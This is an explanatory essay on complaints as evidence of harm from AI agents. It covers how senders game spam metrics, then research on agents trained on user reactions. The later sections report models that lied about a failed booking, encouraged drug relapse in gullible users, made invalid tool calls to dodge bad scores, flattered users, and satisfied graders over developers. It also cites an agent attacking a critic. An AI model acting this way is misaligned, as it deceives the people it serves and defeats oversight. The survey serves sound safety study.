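People who hang up on a fraudulent phone call escape the fraud. Suppose a fraudulent agent calls 10,000 people with a clumsy script and another 10,000 with a more convincing one. Suppose also that 2% of the people who don't pay report the call, but only 1% of those who pay report it that week, because most still believe the story. The more convincing script would then defraud more people but draw fewer reports that week.

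| | Clumsy script | Convincing script |
|---|---|---|
| People who hang up early | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| People who pay | 100 | 300 |
| Reports from people who didn't pay | 198 | 194 |
| Reports from people who paid | 1 | 3 |
| All reports | 199 | 197 |

The second script defrauds three times as many people as the first, while hang-ups fall by a ninth and reports fall slightly. People who pay are less likely to report than people who don't, so reports fall as harm rises, the reverse of the pattern in Section 6. A phone company that judged the scripts by hang-ups and reports would prefer the more harmful one.

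Nearly all the reports in both columns are false alarms, but they are the best evidence available. Someone who saw through the story can explain what the agent pretended to be and what it asked for, and one such account may be enough to justify stopping the calls. A company that receives reports of possible fraud should read them rather than only count them, and should not discard a report because the person who made it lost nothing. This approach stops working when a story is so convincing that hardly anyone sees through it.

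### When should an operator accept people's approval?

People are often the best judges of what is unwelcome to them. They know whether a call was worth the interruption and whether a friend deserved an apology, while a classifier working from one conversation has much less information. An operator who discounts people's praise for their own good, because harmful actions can also draw praise, is being paternalistic.

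Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think each person has to discover their own values, and they don't treat deferring to someone else as harmful in itself. They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also warn that an AI which replaces a user's value judgements with its own may disempower that user, even if its intentions are good. A company that ignored a user's thumbs-up because its own model rated the response poorly would risk disempowering the user in the same way.

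The marketplace experiment also gives the objection some support. Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four runs before revealing which model had represented whom. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The 11 who preferred the Haiku run weren't necessarily mistaken, because each run gave them different things, and someone may reasonably prefer a snowboard at a poor price to a lamp at a good one.

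Approval is much weaker evidence when people lack an important fact. The Reddit users who awarded deltas thought the arguments came from a person, so they weren't approving of persuasion by an AI that had studied their posting history. Users also can't accept a loss on someone else's behalf. A flattered user may accept the risk to their own judgement, but if the flattery leads them not to apologise to someone, they can't accept that loss for the person who was owed the apology.

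If users know the relevant facts and bear the harm themselves, an operator has little reason to overrule them. Otherwise, the operator can give people the missing facts and ask again, which respects their judgement more than ignoring their approval or relying on it.

### Asking again later

A delayed question works best for harms whose results become visible. A thumbs-up given while a user is still drafting a message is weak evidence of how the recipient will react. A week later, the operator could ask whether the user sent the message, what happened, and whether they would send it again. This should reveal some of the regret that Sharma and colleagues could see only when users returned to the same conversation to express it.

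Asking people later reveals less harm if they still believe something false. Someone asked whether Claude helped them uncover a conspiracy will still answer favourably for as long as they believe in it. The operator would have to ask about consequences instead, such as money spent or relationships ended, and then judge whether the agent contributed.

A gradual change of opinion is even harder to detect, because people can't report a change they haven't noticed. An operator can detect it only by comparing the views of people who used different versions of the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations from a single survey, the operator would need about 13,600 people in each group. Velez and colleagues had only 2,566 people in total, but they measured the shift more precisely than a single survey would have because they had also asked for people's views beforehand.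 Even so, the margin of error around their estimate reached zero, and none of their seven weekly surveys found an effect.

### Telling people what happened

Disclosure after the fact can reveal objections people would have had earlier if they had known. Salvi and colleagues tested this by letting participants either keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. About a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

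In the group that used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels, about 21% of participants probably chose a sponsored book and kept it at first. If everyone who later changed their mind came from this 21%, about a quarter of this subgroup did so. Most of the subgroup therefore stayed with a choice that the chatbot had steered them towards, which again supports the objection to overruling them. But with only a dollar at stake, many may not have thought the choice worth reconsidering.

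The wording of a disclosure can also create objections. Participants who had seen warnings and "Sponsored" labels throughout were just as likely to give up their books as those who had seen none, although they learned less that was new. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the explanation, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation, had more effect than the labels. An operator could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts by giving a second group a plain list of the sponsored books without calling it manipulation.

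On ChangeMyView, disclosure produced a much stronger reaction, but it came from moderators, Reddit and the forum at large, so it doesn't show how many of the people who had awarded deltas felt wronged. An operator who wanted to know would have to ask them individually.

Disclosure also depends on the operator knowing about the harm and being willing to admit it. A fraudster won't admit it, and a firm can't disclose that its sales agent is lying if it doesn't know.

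### Asking someone else

Outsiders, who don't share the user's wish to be right, can recognise flattery. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer described a dispute and the community judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average. The community had heard only one side of each story and may have unusual standards, but the result held when the researchers used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

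Outsiders can also look for covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot has to put its arguments in its answers to persuade anyone. Independent auditors could therefore keep asking it the same questions and check whether the answers begin to favour one side. They would need to ask about the right subject, and in the experiment the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was trying to persuade.

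Nobody could have found the bad bargains by reading a single negotiation, because $38 is a believable price for a broken bicycle. To find them, an operator would have to do what Anthropic did and have another agent negotiate the same deal, at least in simulation.

The rival's owner is the most useful outsider for catching the lie about the card terminal, because they would recognise the claim as false as soon as they read it. An operator could search its agent's messages for the names of other companies and send each company a sample of what the agent has said about it.

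## How do senders, operators and complainants game these signals?

Spam reports can keep a sender's mail out of inboxes, so some senders and operators try to reduce complaints without treating people better. Complainants can also abuse the system by reporting people who have done nothing wrong. Most of the evidence comes from email, where the tactics and defences have developed over decades.

### Removing only the people who complain

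A sender can lower its complaint rate by listwashing, which means removing complainants and changing nothing else.

Suppose a sender buys a list of 100,000 addresses. Only 1,000 of these people ever report spam, and each of them has a 20% chance of reporting any given mailing. The first mailing draws 200 reports, a rate of 0.2%. If the sender finds out who complained after each mailing and deletes them, the fifth mailing draws about 82 reports, a rate of 0.08%. That is below Google's recommended limit of 0.1%, even though the sender is still mailing about 99,400 of the original addresses.

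Honest senders also stop mailing people who complain, so the deletions alone don't prove bad faith. In *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations*, Falk (2011) says senders should also find and fix the underlying problem. One way to check is to compare the complaint rate among people receiving their first message with the rate among earlier newcomers. The rate will fall if the sender has fixed the problem, but not if it has only deleted complainants.

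An agent that contacts each stranger only once gains nothing from deleting complainants from its contact list, because it would never have written to them again. But its operator could use past complaints to predict which strangers are likely to object, and have the agent skip them and mislead the rest.

Tiger Technologies' *If someone complains about my mailing list, will you tell me?* describes one web host's defence against listwashing, in which senders remove the people who complain but keep mailing others who never signed up. The company passes on a complainant's address only to customers who have verified every address on their lists. Other customers must delete all unverified addresses, which removes the complainant along with everyone else who may never have signed up. The company does this partly to protect itself, since other mail providers might block all its customers if it became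 known for listwashing. It has limited control, however, because most complaints reach it through services that don't reveal who complained.

### Why Gmail gives senders totals instead of names

Badsender's *Gmail releases its feedback loop and a new unsubscribe button* (2014) shows that Gmail's feedback loop has left out complainants' names from the start. One reason is to protect users' privacy.

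Totals also make listwashing harder, because the sender doesn't know whom to delete. They protect complainants from retaliation too, a real risk when the sender is an agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

Removing the complainant's address from an individual report protects complainants less than reporting only totals, as Gmail does. Falk advises senders to put a code for each recipient where the provider is unlikely to remove it, such as in the message ID, so that they can look up who complained. This doesn't work with Gmail's totals. Google tells senders not to use labels that are unique to each message, and a label for one recipient would never draw enough complaints to appear in Gmail's reports.

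Honest senders lose useful information as a result. Twilio SendGrid warns its customers that they won't know who reported their mail to Gmail, and may not learn of a problem until SendGrid contacts them. When the sender is an agent, its operator can't look up the conversation that caused a complaint. Gmail will send the agent's later emails to the complainant's spam folder, but if the agent also makes phone calls, it may still call that person.

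Google has accepted a similar trade-off in Gmail. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting each user's spam folder so that the messages most likely to be there by mistake were easiest to find, but they warned that this would also help spammers, who regularly send themselves test messages to see what gets through.

### Diluting complaints and spreading them out

A sender can also lower its complaint rate by sending more mail that nobody will complain about. If 10,000 sales emails draw 40 complaints, the rate is 0.4%. Sending another 30,000 messages to friendly accounts or accounts the sender controls lowers it to 0.1%, although the people who received the sales emails are just as annoyed. A firm can also lower its rate unintentionally by sending order receipts from the same domain as its adverts.

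Falk suggests that mailbox providers refuse feedback to senders they suspect of creating bogus accounts to offset a high complaint rate. Gmail counts only recipients it considers "engaged" in its spam rate, which should exclude accounts that never open anything but may not exclude accounts that imitate active readers. Namefi's *The Cat-and-Mouse War of Email Sender Reputation*, a vendor's history of these tricks, describes an industry that sells "warmup networks" and other ways to make a new domain look established, and reports that almost all of them work for a while.

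Dilution works only on a combined rate. An operator who calculates the rate separately for sales emails to strangers will still get 0.4%, however many receipts the firm sends.

Some senders spread their mail over many domains and servers so that none of them attracts much attention. Anti-spam workers call this "snowshoe" spam, after the shoe that spreads a person's weight over snow. Very Good Email's *Spam Glossary* notes that snowshoe senders often conceal who owns their domains, while legitimate companies usually build a reputation on one known domain and a few stable servers.

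One defence is a blocklist, a shared list of senders that mail servers can refuse. Blocklist compilers use spam traps as well as complaints, so spreading the complaints out doesn't hide all the evidence. But blocklists also catch honest senders. In August 2025, contributors to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, discussed how the list's own server had been put on a blocklist run by Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation. One contributor, who helps honest senders get their mail delivered, wrote that Spamhaus had occasionally listed clients who mailed only confirmed subscribers from a single domain. Spamhaus usually corrected these mistakes quickly.

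Spammers are harder to block when they share servers with legitimate senders. MediaPost's *Busting Google's Bulwark* reports Spamhaus's complaint that spammers send through Google's shared servers and use its legitimate customers as "human shields". Blocklisting those servers would stop the customers' mail too.

An operator that gives each of its 700 agents a separate domain will look like a snowshoe spammer, even if it only wanted to tell the agents apart.

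### False "not spam" votes

Spammers have also taken over other people's email accounts and programmed them to click "Not spam" on the spammers' own mail. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found this in four months of votes at a large webmail provider. The votes led the provider's filter to classify the spam as legitimate, so the spammers could use the same servers for longer.

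An account that moves a few messages out of the spam folder looks ordinary, so checking accounts one at a time is unlikely to expose the attack. Ramachandran and colleagues instead clustered accounts that behaved alike. They identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over, nearly ten times as many as they found with clustering methods designed to catch accounts that send spam. The false positive rate was 0.17%, which by the usual definition means wrongly flagging 1,700 of every million honest accounts.

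Spammers at the time could also create accounts in bulk. *BotGraph*, a study of two months of Hotmail logs, found that automated programs had created more than 26 million of over 500 million accounts. Spammers used those accounts to send mail, but anyone who controls an account can also vote with it.

False votes continued after these studies. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large campaigns against Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. Such votes can directly lower a sender's spam rate, because Google counts a message that someone moves out of spam as if it had gone straight to the inbox, so each false vote adds to the rate's denominator.

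Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the filter's training. Before launching a retrained filter, engineers should also compare its decisions with the old filter's and test it on a fixed set of messages with known labels. These checks can catch a filter that has suddenly become more lenient, but they may miss a slow attack that changes the filter a little with each retraining, unless the fixed set contains the kind of spam the attackers are promoting.

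### How operators keep the count low

An operator can reduce complaints by making them harder to submit. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging in part that it made Prime subscriptions hard to cancel. Customers could join with one or two clicks, but according to the FTC's complaint, cancelling meant going through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

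Cancelling a subscription, like complaining, is a sign that a customer is unhappy. A company that counted only completed cancellations would have undercounted the people who wanted to leave. It would be better to count everyone who opened the first cancellation page. The settlement was large but came more than two years after the lawsuit began, so a regulator can punish this tactic without restoring the signal in time to help most of the people affected.

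Email limits this kind of obstruction because the mailbox provider controls the spam button. A sender who hides the unsubscribe link may get fewer unsubscribes but more spam reports. When an agent talks to people on its operator's own website, the operator controls every button on the page, so people have no independent one to press.

Operators can also count only the complaints that arrive through an official form. In the AI Village case, Rob Pike protested on Bluesky and two other programmers replied to the agent. If Sage had counted only complaints made through a form, it would have recorded none. The US rule that lets people refuse calls and texts by any reasonable method prevents companies from ignoring opt-outs this way, but it doesn't cover complaints about what an agent said.

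The choice of denominator can also make a bad record look good. In an extreme example from Falk, the same ten complaints come to 0.1% of everything a sender mailed but 2% of what reached inboxes, which is probably enough for the provider to block the sender.

Operators have even more choice in how to calculate the complaint rate when their agents hold conversations. If an agent sends 1,000 people five messages each and 20 of them complain, the complaint rate is 0.4% per message and 2% per person. The operator could halve the per-message rate by having the agent split each message in two, but the per-person rate would stay the same.

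A complaint rate can be odd without any manipulation. Falk points out that a company mailing only on weekdays can have a rate above 100% on Saturday, when people catch up on the week's email and the company sends almost nothing.

### False reports and sign-up attacks

People can also use complaints to attack others. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN news app in Apple's and Google's app stores. Bursztein describes this as one of the worst attempts to misuse feedback that Google saw that year. He also found a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. He argues that any system that punishes people based on feedback will attract attempts to get innocent people punished.

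A single false report usually does little harm. Fastmail's *What if "This is spam" really isn't?* tells users who have clicked the wrong button that most providers look for several reports. This protects against accidents, but an organised group can easily submit several false reports.

Bursztein recommends never linking feedback directly to a penalty. The company should first check whether the reports are authentic and compare them with other evidence. It also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from fake praise paid for it, because attackers have bought fake likes for other people's content to get those people penalised. If an operator automatically switches off an agent at a certain number of complaints, competitors can shut it down by filing enough false ones. But the agent may go on harming people while the operator waits for confirmation.

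In a sign-up attack, an attacker enters a victim's address into the sign-up forms of hundreds or thousands of mailing lists, which leads to genuine complaints against innocent senders. Word to the Wise's *Subscription bombing, ESPs and Spamhaus* (2016) describes a wave of these attacks that made people's mailboxes unusable. The victims had good reason to report the mail as spam, because they had never asked for it. Spamhaus added the networks the mail came from to its blocklist, although the only fault of the companies running the lists was accepting sign-ups without checking them.

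Each list gained only one new subscriber, but companies that send mail for many clients could search across all their clients' lists. Some did, and found addresses that had joined hundreds at once. Word to the Wise advised removing those addresses, or at least requiring their owners to confirm that they wanted the mail. As with the agents on iLands, the burden was visible only to someone who could add up everything a person received.

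Current practice tries to prevent the problem at sign-up. According to *Spamhaus blocklist listings*, a guide for customers of the mailing company Customer.io, Spamhaus typically requires one or more fixes before it removes a sender from its blocklist. These include adding a test that blocks automated sign-ups and emailing new subscribers to ask them to confirm. Confirmation protects the sender's reputation better than it protects the victim, who may still receive a thousand requests to confirm. Senders also lose subscribers who wanted the mail but missed the request.

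An agent that responds to web enquiries has the same weakness. Anyone can type a stranger's phone number into the form, and the agent will call a person who never enquired.

### Deciding whose reports to trust

One defence against false reports is to give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, give each user of an email service a trust score T between 0 and 1, starting at 0 for new users. If someone is among the first to report a message that the system then identifies as spam, their score rises:

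new T = T + α × (1 − T)

If they click "Not spam" on a message that the system has identified as spam, it falls:

new T = T − β × T

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, control how quickly users gain and lose trust. Users whose trust scores pass a threshold join a trusted group. When members of this group report a message, the system adds up their scores and labels the message as spam if the total is high enough.

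Zheleva and colleagues tried this on real reports from a large email provider. The trusted group contained 34,803 people, less than 1% of the provider's accounts. On an average day, 43.8% of the known spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter were reported by at least one member of the group. Members sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for other users. But coverage fell sharply when the system required more than one trusted report, as a real system probably would.

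Nobody was trying to cheat in that test, so they also simulated 1,000 users, 15% of whom were malicious. The malicious users reported correctly 30% of the time to build trust, and honest users made mistakes 20% of the time.

| Trust gained (α) | Trust lost (β) | Malicious share of the trusted group | Honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
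| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |

With the most lenient setting, 14% of the trusted group were malicious, barely below the 15% among all users. The strictest setting excluded every malicious user, but also more than a fifth of the honest ones. It excluded roughly 17 more malicious users and 180 more honest ones than the setting above it in the table.

The strictest setting is especially hard on newcomers. Users can gain trust only once a day, so a new user needs at least 22 days of correct reports to reach the simulation's threshold of 0.9. One mistaken "Not spam" click then cuts a score of 0.9 to 0.09, and recovering takes another 21 days. Even the reliable users in the real data mostly reported on only a few days a month.

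Judging reports by the reporter's record suits spam because the same people receive it every day. Cloudmark, which sells a spam filter with its own measure of reporters' reputations, aims to identify a new attack from the first few reports. But someone an agent cheats once will probably complain only once, with no record of earlier reports. A system that ignored unproven reporters would therefore ignore nearly everyone the agent had harmed.

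The trust score also measures how often a user agrees with other users, who may be wrong. If an agent misleads older people and treats everyone else well, the older people's reports will disagree with the majority and may look unreliable. The formula lowers trust only for false "Not spam" clicks, so a user who reports everything as spam may keep a high score. Zheleva and colleagues considered this a minor threat, because such an attacker would need many accounts that receive the same legitimate mail as other users. False accusations are a central worry for complaints about an agent, but penalizing them would also discourage honest people who weren't sure they were right.

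Limits on how many reports each account can file stop one person from flooding the system. But Bursztein observes that such limits encourage attackers to buy fake and stolen accounts, and attributes much of the black market in accounts to these limits. The limits can also block reports from honest people who share an account or an internet connection. For example, an advice charity that files complaints for fifty pensioners would look much like an attacker.

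Human reviewers can recognise the charity and take a newcomer's complaint seriously, but their time is limited. At five minutes each, 10,000 complaints take 833 hours, about five months of one person's full-time work. An operator with a backlog will be tempted to start with familiar reporters and well-written complaints, which again puts newcomers last.

### When AI writes the complaints

Writing a detailed complaint used to take some effort, which discouraged people from filing false ones in bulk. AI has removed most of that effort. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. In July 2025 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-written junk and that only about one in twenty had identified a real flaw. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January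 2026, which removed one motive for sending junk but also a reward for honest researchers.

Agents have also submitted a false report and responded to real complaints on their own, as the Philadelphia, Shambaugh and iLands cases show. The attack on Shambaugh might make other volunteers hesitate to reject an agent's work. An iLands agent disputed only one critical article, but a company with thousands of agents could dispute every complaint with almost no effort, while each complainant would have to reply in their own time. None of these cases was an organised attempt to manipulate a complaint count, but they show that agents can already carry out each step such an attempt would require.

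Agents could make coordinated complaints harder to detect by varying their wording and timing. The complaints would still have to share a target, so clustering could find them. But a real scandal looks similar, because many people who have never complained before suddenly object to the same agent. AI help also makes honest complaints look alike, since people who lack the time or language skills to write a letter may ask the same few chatbots to write it. Rejecting complaints that look AI-written would exclude these people.

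Checking whether the complainant had any contact with the agent is more reliable than judging how the complaint is written. Spam buttons do this automatically, since people can report only messages they have received. An operator could give each email or call a hard-to-guess reference number and ask complainants to quote it, or it could search its logs for the complainant's address. An attacker could then file false complaints only from accounts the agent had contacted.

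That check would exclude bystanders who never received a message from the agent, such as the owner of the rival card-terminal business. The operator can still verify the owner's complaint by searching the agent's emails for the name of the business, but only if someone reads the complaint before a filter discards it for lacking a reference number.

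## What happens when an agent is trained to avoid bad reactions?

The senders and operators in Section 8 keep complaints low on purpose. Training can teach an agent the same tactics even if nobody wants it to use them. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model try many actions, scores the results, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. If complaints lower the score, training favours whatever reduces complaints, including behaviour that doesn't help the people affected.

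### A penalty for each complaint

The simplest objective of this kind is:

score = task reward − w × number of complaints

The weight w is the penalty for each complaint. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of complaints is the number of people harmed multiplied by the chance that a harmed person is heard. That chance depends on the steps in Section 1, so the agent can raise its score by making any of those steps less likely to happen.

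| What falls | How a sales agent could lower it |
|---|---|
| Harm | It stops making false claims |
| Noticing | It makes claims that a shopkeeper can't easily check |
| Tracing | It leaves out the firm's name |
| Access to a channel | It ends the chat before the customer can ask for a manager |
| Willingness to report | It picks people who rarely complain, or makes complaining unpleasant, as the attack on Scott Shambaugh did |

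Only the change in the first row makes anyone better off, and it may not earn the agent the most reward. Suppose an agent emails 10,000 shopkeepers, harms 2% of them with false claims and makes 300 sales. Half of the shopkeepers complain about 10% of the harms they suffer, and the other half complain about 1%. The agent gains one point for each sale and loses five for each complaint. Harming 100 people brings in 20 extra sales, and there are enough shopkeepers who rarely complain to fill the whole list.

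| What the agent does | Sales | People harmed | Complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 300 | 200 | 11 | 245 |
| Halves its false claims | 280 | 100 | 5.5 | 252.5 |
| Emails only quiet shopkeepers | 300 | 200 | 2 | 290 |
| Emails only quiet shopkeepers and halves its false claims | 280 | 100 | 1 | 275 |
| Emails only quiet shopkeepers and doubles its false claims | 340 | 400 | 4 | 320 |

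Halving the false claims cuts complaints by 50%, but switching to quiet shopkeepers cuts them by 82% and costs no sales. After the switch, honesty no longer pays. The penalty deters a false claim only if:

w × r > g

Here r is the chance that a harmed person complains, and g is the agent's gain from harming one person, 0.2 sales. On the original list r averages 0.055, so each harm lowers the agent's score by an average of 5 × 0.055 = 0.275 points, which is more than the gain. Among quiet shopkeepers the average loss is only 0.05 points, so the last strategy in the table scores best. The operator would see 64% fewer complaints and 13% more sales, while the agent would harm twice as many people.

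### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn such tactics from ratings. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small and already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, training made the model more likely to answer as it had in conversations the users liked, and less likely to answer as it had in those they disliked.

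In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned not to mention it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had failed. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. The booking had still failed, but the user was less likely to notice.

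In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by descriptions of the users, which portrayed the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

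Such a small minority can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. Suppose encouragement gains one point from a user who wants it and loses one from anyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would lose 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points per conversation on average. A model that encouraged only the 2% would gain 0.02 points per conversation on average, so an operator watching the average rating would see a small improvement.

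Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and they showed none for the model that targeted 2% of users. Reading a model's written reasoning didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues examined a therapy chatbot trained with 10% of users rewarding encouragement. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a reviewer skimming its logs might have thought it meant well but had poor judgement.

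All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their other settings, in which users enjoyed the harmful things they were advised to do, was unrealistic. The booking result depends least on the simulation, because real customers also dislike bad news and can't see when a tool call fails.

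### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that people can attach to its replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. About one reply in a thousand gets one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

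| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. The version with the highest weight sometimes said it repeatedly, even to people who were still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

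The goodbyes are easy to spot but probably account for little of the gain. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, an extra 2.1 goodbyes per hundred replies would raise hearts by about 2%, but hearts rose by 28%. Most of the rest seems to come from a more cheerful tone, which is harder to classify as an improvement or a trick. Someone who wants company may well prefer it. But the model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for saying no.

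Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of people using it at work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, this training reduced messages from dissatisfied users by 3.13% and increased the share of the agent's edits that people kept by 2.28%.

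Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring after its monitoring showed that Composer was editing less and less.

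Feedback had the opposite effect at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of the company's social chatbots, reports that people often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Neither result reflects how often people needed a question. The earlier agent asked too many because questions were safe, while Meta's model undervalued them because they often got no thumbs-up.

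Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for an agent to cheat undetected, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. Each trick then reveals a problem that developers can fix. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and usually react within an hour. A shopkeeper can't so easily test an agent's claim about a rival's card terminal, and may never write back.

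### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows what can happen when a company trains and tests a model on the same kind of feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

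Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The new version did well, but a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups can be expected to earn them in a test too, so the result was weak evidence that anything else had improved. The new version also did well on tests with prepared questions, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery.

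Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, called HH internally, felt off and was too keen to validate people and keep them talking. But A/B testers had preferred HH to the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI released it.

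The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal users had hated HH straight away. These users' public complaints were useful partly because OpenAI had not used them to train or choose the model.

The accounts differ on how much the ratings mattered. OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its longer account lists thumbs data as one of several likely contributors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams identified too much weight on conversations that users had liked as the single cause. None of the accounts describes a version trained without the thumbs data, so the size of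 its effect is unknown.

The complaints also had a limited effect. OpenAI restored a version called GG, which was also too flattering, by chief executive Sam Altman's description of the last couple of updates. The company made GG the default again because it didn't want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding.

### Behaving well for the grader

An agent trained on complaints might also learn to take into account who is counting the complaints. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for a similar habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. These versions had no safety training, so they differed from the public release of o3.

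The team wanted to know whether a model follows its developer's wishes or does whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards. The two usually coincide, so the model's behaviour doesn't show which it is following. To separate them, the team made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

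| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so testing only that condition would have suggested that training had made it more trustworthy. In other tests, o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so a search of their written reasoning would have missed some cases.

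The study involved no complaints from affected people, so applying its findings to complaints is an inference. If the same tendency appeared in an agent penalized for complaints, the agent might treat people well on channels where it believed complaints were recorded and worse elsewhere. The operator couldn't detect this from its complaint figures, which would cover only the recorded channels.

### Should developers keep reactions out of training?

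Some researchers would keep reactions out of training and use them only to check the result. If an agent hasn't been trained on complaints, a fall in complaints is reasonable evidence that it is treating people better, because it has had no pressure to hide what it does. Training on complaints creates that pressure, so a later fall could mean either better treatment or better concealment. A developer who trains on every signal has none left for distinguishing between the two.

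The opposing view is that unused reactions are wasted. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) call discarding them a "significant missed opportunity", since people's follow-up messages often explain what was wrong. Han and colleagues add that the usual alternative, paid raters following written guidelines, may not share ordinary users' priorities. It also seems wrong to collect a person's objection and then let the agent repeat the mistake with the next person.

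Kleine Buening and colleagues have a method that uses the content of an objection as well as the fact that someone objected. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been:

adjustment = ln [P(word | conversation and complaint) / P(word | conversation)]

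If the probability of the word after "YES" falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the adjustment is ln(0.1) = −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in future. The probability of "YES" itself may barely change. A simple penalty would have applied to the whole answer, including the part that was right.

They tried this on about 14,000 real conversations. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of chat quality and from 83.9 to 85.0 on following instructions. A smaller model improved more on chat, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding questions. The method learns from users' replies, so the team had to leave out about 6,000 conversations in which the user never wrote a second message. Some of those users had presumably got what they wanted, and others may have given up.

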